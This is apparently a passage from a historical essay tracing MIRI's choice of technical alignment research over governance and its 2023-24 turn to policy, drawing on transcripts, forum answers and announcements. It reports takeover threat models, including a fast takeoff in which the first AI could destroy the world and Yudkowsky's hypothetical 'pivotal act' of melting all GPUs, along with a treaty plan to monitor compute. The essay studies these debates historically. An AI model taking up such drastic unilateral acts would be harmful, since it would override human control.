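All of this criticism was written after the turn to governance, and all of it except Taylor's essay after ChatGPT's release. Later events are evidence of bad earlier motives only to the extent that such motives made those events more likely. Suppose the critical sense has a 30 per cent chance of being right. Funded fellows in Congress by 2023 were perhaps 90 per cent likely if it is right, and perhaps 80 per cent likely if the early researchers simply believed that governments would need advice. The likelihood ratio is 9/8, which raises the probability from 30 to about 33 per cent. A larger increase would require evidence that sincere people were less likely to fund fellowships than this estimate assumes.

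The people in the field had also changed. In 2015 it had a few dozen researchers at most, and the Horizon fellows were not among them. A movement can also begin with one motive and acquire others once it has salaries, offices and a reputation to protect. Campos and Schiff describe AI-risk philanthropy as closer to an elite-led project than to a mass movement, and as unusually focused on technical rather than social problems. If its leaders had decided around 2015 that politics was the way to grow, they were very slow to act on that decision.

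What people gave up to join the field would be better evidence of their motives. The early members of the Yale group, who were unpaid or poorly paid, may have wanted influence or the chance to be first in a new field, but they can't have joined for the salary. Someone who took a well-paid policy fellowship in 2023 could have had any of these motives, or could simply have been worried about AI.

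## Why MIRI kept to technical research, and why it later changed

MIRI's leaders considered governance several times between 2006 and 2021, and each time they put something else first. They explained themselves in public, so their reasons are unusually easy to date. There were four:

- A fast takeoff would give institutions no time to respond.
- Governments and academics would handle the problem badly even with plenty of time.
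- MIRI was better suited to mathematics than to politics.
- Policy could only postpone a disaster unless somebody also solved alignment.

Someone could accept any one of these reasons and reject the rest; they might, for example, think governments are competent but too slow. MIRI gave up only some of these reasons when it changed course, so it matters which ones it held and when.

### How many people have to cooperate?

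Yudkowsky (2008) set out the basic argument in a chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people have to go along with them.

- A unanimous plan fails if one person or small group refuses.
- A majoritarian plan needs most members of some large existing group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the countries in the United Nations.
- A local plan needs enough talent, determination and money in one place to finish a particular task.

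He thought unanimous plans were hopeless. Majoritarian plans sometimes work, but they require building a movement over many years, beating its opponents and getting lucky with events, and history books mostly cover the movements that succeeded. He told anyone unwilling to devote a whole life to such a plan not to bother, and added that one life would not be enough. A local plan might need $100 million, which is hard to raise, but raising it is far easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

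His preference also depended on how he expected AI to develop. A majority can restrain a few bad actors only if no single actor can ruin everything at once. With a fast takeoff, the first advanced AI system could do that, and the outcome would depend on the project that built it. This argument had nothing to do with deep learning, since a draft of the same chapter, Yudkowsky (2006), dates from August 2006.

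As early as 2003, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the institute that it was neglecting politics. He did so in a critique of its guidelines for AI developers, answering Yudkowsky's 2001 prediction that any rules Congress passed for AI would be unworkable and that the most advanced projects would attract the researchers best able to make AI safe. Hibbard thought history showed the danger of relying on individuals' good intentions, and he wanted governments to regulate AI.

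Hibbard had suggested building machines that wanted people to be happy and recognised happiness from faces and voices. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky objected that a powerful machine of this kind might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. His objection also applies to regulation, although he did not present it that way, because if he was right, a government that required Hibbard's design would have enforced a fatal mistake.

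### The move to mathematics in 2013

In April 2013 MIRI (2013) announced a shift towards mathematics. It planned to turn vague philosophical questions about Friendly AI into problems exact enough for mathematicians to work on. Its example was the "Löbian obstacle", which concerns an AI system that can rewrite itself.

Suppose that such a system will switch to a new version of itself only if it can prove that the new version will act safely. The new version will also decide what to do by proving things. The old version therefore has to be sure that whatever the new one proves is true. If both use the same formal system T, the old version needs to prove in T, for each relevant statement P, that

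if T proves P, then P is true.

Löb's theorem (1955) states that a formal system T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that T can already prove. An AI that reasons in T therefore couldn't trust a new version of itself that also used T without working out all the new version's conclusions in advance, which would defeat the purpose of building a more capable successor. It could trust a successor that used a weaker formal system, but the next successor would need an even weaker one.

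In MIRI's published transcript of an October 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky said he did not consider the Löbian obstacle an important barrier to AI. He valued it because it was crisp enough for other people to start working on, and he found such problems extremely hard to produce.

Muehlhauser told the same meeting that he had turned from strategy to technical research because other groups had taken over the strategy work and he thought nobody else would make the technical progress. He also expected that some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to design a safe system. One was how easily a nearly safe design could turn out worse than a machine that was indifferent to humans. He added that technical problems attracted exceptionally able researchers more easily than strategic ones and got more attention from academics. He hoped to get the new recruits thinking about strategy later,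 and was starting a reading group with some of them on a draft of *Superintelligence*.

Muehlhauser had already made the point about academics to MIRI's supporters. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, he reported that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft of MIRI's first mathematical result within hours, and he contrasted this with how slowly academics had responded to work in philosophy and forecasting. He had a reason to make the most of an early success, since supporters might fund the new programme, but he gave much the same argument to a sceptical audience that October.

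In 2013 MIRI wanted academic respect and recruits, and both aims drew it away from strategy and towards mathematics. This makes the governance turn harder to reconcile with the credibility and field-building explanations.

MIRI was still doing strategic research in 2013, and *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) covers enough of it that the technical work needed a separate review. But MIRI had decided that good strategic research was hard to buy, because so few people could contribute and newcomers had so little to read. At about that time, a critic on the forum LessWrong asked Muehlhauser why MIRI wasn't recruiting strategists as energetically as mathematicians. Muehlhauser thought Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few others had already found most of the easy insights. He also admitted that MIRI's strategy meetings soon reached arguments that some people present had known for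 at least five years but nobody had written down. The critic called this crazy and had a point, because MIRI had partly caused the shortage of strategists that it gave as a reason for doing something else.

### Would the president read the letter?

At the October meeting, Holden Karnofsky argued that the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained, and that it needed to become an academic field like string theory, with many brilliant people working on it. He thought people had in the past recognised certain technologies as dangerous and agreed not to do certain things with them until they were ready, often with the government taking control.

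Yudkowsky said he would be more enthusiastic if he could picture how it would happen. He guessed that about 90 per cent of the work on a Friendly AI was building the AI to an unusually rigorous standard, and only 10 per cent concerned its goals. An open field that taught everyone how to build a safe system would therefore teach reckless groups most of what they needed to build an unsafe one. Muehlhauser said he was trying to work with academics every morning, and he thought the question of secrecy mattered more than whether to work with them.

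Jacob Steinhardt pointed out that building safety into an AI system from the start takes less technical research than adding it later, but more persuasion, because someone has to convince the builders to do it. MIRI preferred to design for safety from the start, even though it doubted its ability to persuade. Unless it or its allies built the system, it had chosen the approach that relied more on persuasion.

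Yudkowsky's doubts began with researchers, because he had noticed that people who invented theories of Friendly AI hardly ever tried to break them, whereas any expert in computer security would. Karnofsky's simpler explanation was that people don't criticise their own ideas much on subjects they don't take seriously, and that they would start to once the field had some standing. Dario Amodei objected that Yudkowsky's argument was circular, since his examples of other people's failings all came from the field whose value was in dispute.

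They then discussed governments. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard got Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear chain reactions, and Roosevelt paid attention. Yudkowsky thought this "totally wouldn't happen nowadays". Amodei replied that the geneticist George Church had written to President Obama and received $100 million, though he conceded that it had taken more than one letter. Karnofsky mentioned the worry that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, might destroy the Earth. Amodei considered that danger very remote, but it had still received some attention.

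Yudkowsky answered by ranking threats from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology (machines built on the scale of molecules) and Friendly AI. He thought the limit of what governments could grasp lay between viruses and nanotechnology. Amodei doubted that viruses were close to that limit, and believed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns.

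In MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, on 16 January 2014, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky returned to Einstein's letter. Yudkowsky had the impression that Obama would not read such a letter and that society had become worse at handling strange emergencies. Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that a richer world has more institutions and more people free to think about odd problems. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have expected the same, but asked whether anyone could see evidence for it. He thought the world was not doing very well at dismantling the nuclear weapons of the former Soviet republics, yet Muehlhauser later chose that work as his example of successful philanthropy.

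Neither man had much evidence. The 2016 White House report partly supported each of them, because officials read the argument about an intelligence explosion but decided that it should hardly affect policy. Yudkowsky also asked whether their disagreement came from different pictures of how AI would develop, and Karnofsky thought that was possible. Their dispute about the competence of institutions may largely have been about how much time those institutions would have, since a government that needs ten years to understand a danger is adequate if the danger takes thirty years to arrive but useless against a takeoff that lasts a month.

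### Soares and global coordination

Nate Soares took over from Muehlhauser in June 2015 and answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum ten days later. When asked which part of reducing existential risk was most neglected, he named policy work and international coordination. He wrote that somebody had to make sure people actually built an aligned AI, and that this would be much harder during an arms race. In his new job he expected to think "lots more about global coordination" and much less about particular mathematical problems.

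MIRI in 2015 was less purely technical than its reputation suggested. But when Soares listed how MIRI measured its success, he included papers, conferences, forum posts, workshop participants, researchers and dollars, but nothing related to policy. The biggest change he planned for the organisation was more contact with mainstream academia. MIRI had three researchers at the time, and a fourth was due to join in August.

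Soares saw only two routes to a good outcome. In one, somebody builds an aligned AI powerful enough to stop anyone else from setting off an intelligence explosion. In the other, the world coordinates well enough to proceed slowly, or to wait until scientists can run copies of human brains on computers. He thought both looked very hard and considered aligned AI "slightly more promising", but he strongly supported attempts to improve the odds of coordination.

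A slight difference in odds is a modest reason to spend nearly all of an organisation's money on one route. Comparative advantage, or doing the work where you add most relative to others, probably explains the rest of the decision. Soares could name only two people outside MIRI, Stuart Russell and Stuart Armstrong, who worked directly on the technical problems he cared about. He wrote that if MIRI didn't exist, he would suggest that people build something like it.

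One questioner feared that MIRI's research would help others build unsafe AI. Soares accepted that it might shorten the time available, but he still preferred ten years leading to systems built on solid theory over twenty years leading to improvised systems with a year of safety patches added. Someone who expected governments to use the extra ten years well would find that choice much less attractive. His answer suggests that he was interested in coordination but did not count on it.

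### The same results as everyone else

MIRI's strategy update of April 2017 is a useful check on the deep-learning explanation, because MIRI's staff had seen the same results as the people who were then moving into governance. Senior staff disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive, but on average they considered an earlier arrival moderately more likely than they had a year or two before. They mentioned AlphaGo, the growing supply of money and talent, and leading laboratories that now openly aimed at general AI. They still thought it quite possible that nobody would succeed by 2035.

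They concluded that relationships with the existing laboratories had become more important, since fewer new competitors would have time to appear, and that research had to suit systems resembling current machine learning. Someone with Allan Dafoe's training could easily have taken the first conclusion as a reason to study how companies behave. But MIRI mainly changed its technical programme, and from 2017 to 2020 it concentrated on a new line of alignment research that required far more engineering.

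So public results shortened timelines at MIRI, as the deep-learning explanation predicts, and it responded with different technical work. In December 2020 Soares announced that the new programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI then spent two years looking for a better plan.

### Technical research without the pessimism

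Groups could also stay technical for other reasons. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, concentrated on the technical problem. Russell's central idea was that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and learn it by observing them. This idea depends little on expecting a fast takeoff or having a low opinion of governments. The centre belonged to a university with a strong computer-science department, where professors could train doctoral students in subjects their colleagues recognised. Daniel Dewey had found technical research easier to expand than strategy for much the same reason.

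Russell was happy to take part in politics. He campaigned against autonomous weapons and appeared at the end of *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny killer drones, which campaigners showed at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in November 2017. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee how he thought the United States should regulate AI. His centre could specialise in technical research while he argued for new rules, because he thought both were worthwhile.

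Comparative advantage is the only explanation that clearly applies to both organisations. A group's staying technical is therefore poor evidence that it expected a small team or a fast takeoff. Those beliefs do more to explain why MIRI's leaders were so pessimistic about the alternatives.

### Governance in the 2021 discussions

By September 2021, Yudkowsky's argument no longer depended on a small team. In a long online conversation, he and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed what would happen after somebody built general AI. Yudkowsky thought that, in the best case, only a few groups would have it for the first three months to two years. After that, he thought, too many people would have it, and one of them would increase its abilities enough to destroy the world.

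To prevent this, one of the early groups would have to use its AI for what he called a "pivotal act", one drastic enough to stop everyone else. His standard example was releasing microscopic self-copying machines to melt every graphics processor, the type of chip that trains most AI. He said he did not plan to do this and only wanted to show how large such an act would have to be. He also said that nothing large enough was inside the Overton window, the range of policies that people in politics will consider. He reasoned that if any act that didn't require superintelligence were enough, people could already perform it, and he knew of no such act.

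A worldwide halt to AI development would be such an act, and it would not require superintelligence. Yudkowsky left it out because he did not believe governments would agree to it. In a question session that month, an anonymous guest suggested that humanity's failure to agree not to build the technology was surely a coordination problem. Yudkowsky replied that, relative to any level of coordination he could imagine, the problem was technical.

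Another guest asked about making the public afraid of this research. Yudkowsky doubted that fear would delay it by more than a few months or years, and asked what the point of a delay would be "if we all die at the end". He expected frightened voters to hand the work to a government project, which would be harder to improve than DeepMind, and officials to conclude that their own country had to build the AI first. When MIRI published the session, however, he added that some leaders of the top laboratories might well prefer cooperation to catastrophe, and he passed on a colleague's warning that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling.

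These answers also limit what new beliefs about large laboratories can explain. Yudkowsky now expected DeepMind or a similar company to build general AI first, and he still saw little use for governance. His view depended on how quickly the technology would spread from the first company to the tenth. Someone who believes that general AI will stay expensive for decades can hope to regulate a handful of companies, but Yudkowsky expected the technology to stay with so few companies for two years at most.

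### The reversal

During 2023, MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority, ahead of research, and it announced the change in January 2024. Harlan Stewart, who edits its newsletter, explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development "for a very long time".

The January announcement was more specific about what had changed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, impressed some staff more than they had expected and made a few even more pessimistic. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers estimated how long general AI would take to arrive, and the median was nine years. Meanwhile, the public and politicians took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spoke out, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind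 and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

MIRI's own outreach was part of the evidence. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, under an international agreement that countries would enforce. According to Stewart, the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. That December, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, was one of sixteen people at a Senate forum on AI risk. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened the forum by asking each of them how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

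Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had doubted that anyone could explain the problem to politicians. Karnofsky and Amodei were closer to the truth about whether politicians would listen. It was still unclear whether politicians would do anything useful, and MIRI still described its policy work as very unlikely to save the world, though it thought every other plan was worse.

MIRI did not revise all four of its reasons. It had clearly revised its distrust of governments, but it still feared a fast takeoff. That fear had never been a reason to reject every kind of governance. A fast takeoff rules out plans in which officials react once it has begun, but a ban on building the system has to come earlier anyway. For a ban, the speed of the takeoff therefore matters much less than whether people get a warning beforehand. ChatGPT served as a warning in a way that AlphaGo had not, because anyone could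 try it.

The belief that policy is useless without a technical solution changed most. Suppose that a good outcome requires both an alignment solution, with probability t, and enough coordination to use it, with probability c. The chance of success is then t × c. If t is 2 per cent, a campaign that raises c from 10 to 20 per cent adds only 0.2 percentage points. Now suppose that an agreement could hold without an alignment solution, and that humanity would have a 50 per cent chance of putting the extra time to good use in some other way. The same campaign adds 5 percentage points, which is 25 times as much. (These figures are invented.)

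By 2024 MIRI's leaders had a purpose in mind for a long delay, which Yudkowsky had been unable to see in 2021. He and Soares thought that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to halt AI development, find ways to make people smarter, perhaps by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people. Readers of the announcement quickly objected that copying a mind looked many decades away and might itself be dangerous. But the plan shows that growing despair about alignment could make policy more attractive as well as less, because people too pessimistic to want more time for alignment research could still want time to make humans smarter.

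One staff member dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term and that MIRI should do more of it to help regulators. MIRI partly did this by starting a technical governance research team, initially Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, to examine proposals such as AI companies' safety policies, answer government consultations and advise policymakers. It also hired people to write and deal with the media, which its mathematicians had never had to do full-time.

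### From a book to a draft treaty

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They argue that developers grow modern AI through training instead of designing it, so nobody can reliably choose what goals it ends up with. They ask governments to sign a treaty banning further progress towards superintelligence and to put large collections of advanced chips under international monitoring. MIRI's best-known researchers were now asking ordinary readers to support a ban, whereas in 2013 the institute had asked donors to pay for mathematicians.

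Two months later the technical governance team published a draft of such an agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited how much compute anyone could use to train a model. Because the members would not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners did with them. The agreement would also forbid research that might lead to superintelligence or make cheating easier. The team thought the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but admitted that the political will did not exist.

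In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky thought unanimous plans were hopeless because a single defector could defeat them. A worldwide ban looks like such a plan, but it becomes a majoritarian one, which doesn't need everyone's cooperation, if training a dangerous system takes thousands of specialised processors that only a few factories can make. The main powers can then deny those processors to everyone else. Someone who still expected a few clever people with ordinary computers to build the first advanced AI would see little point in the draft treaty.

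Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that systems such as GPT-3 generalised with simpler designs than he had expected. In the session with anonymous guests, he added that he was unpleasantly surprised by how quickly such systems improved with more compute. MIRI's governance proposals therefore rest on a belief about compute that its leaders acquired some years before they took up governance. MIRI did not list this belief among its reasons for changing course, and it seems to have influenced what MIRI proposed more than the decision to turn to governance.

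The team warned that new development methods could make the agreement less effective, which would happen if Steven Byrnes is right about brain-like AI.

### What does MIRI's case say about the five explanations?

Money is the hardest explanation to judge from MIRI's history. The large 2017 grant paid for technical work that MIRI had chosen four years earlier, so it may have helped MIRI continue that work but cannot have prompted the choice. When MIRI changed direction, it had not held a fundraiser since 2019, and Stewart mentioned plans for a new one only after describing the new priorities. There is no sign that a donor asked for the change, but MIRI's statements probably wouldn't mention such a request, and a group that expects to raise money soon may consider what the public will support.

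MIRI's history mostly shows that the causes proposed by the other four explanations were not enough by themselves. Its leaders shortened their timelines and came to expect large laboratories to lead, but they stayed with technical research. Seeking recruits and academic respect led them into mathematics. Each of these causes could still have moved other people toward governance, particularly political scientists who already believed that institutions can learn. People with that belief needed only a reason to care about AI, whereas MIRI's leaders had cared about AI for years but still had to be convinced of this.

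ChatGPT and the reaction to it gave MIRI that reason, so John Kingdon's idea of a policy window fits MIRI's reversal best. In 2017, people such as Carrick Flynn and Miles Brundage had prepared for a window without seeing one, whereas MIRI waited until it could see politicians paying attention. Its governance team had two members in spring 2024 and planned to have five to eight by the end of the year. By then, Dafoe's research agenda was more than five years old, and CSET had been working in Washington for about as long.
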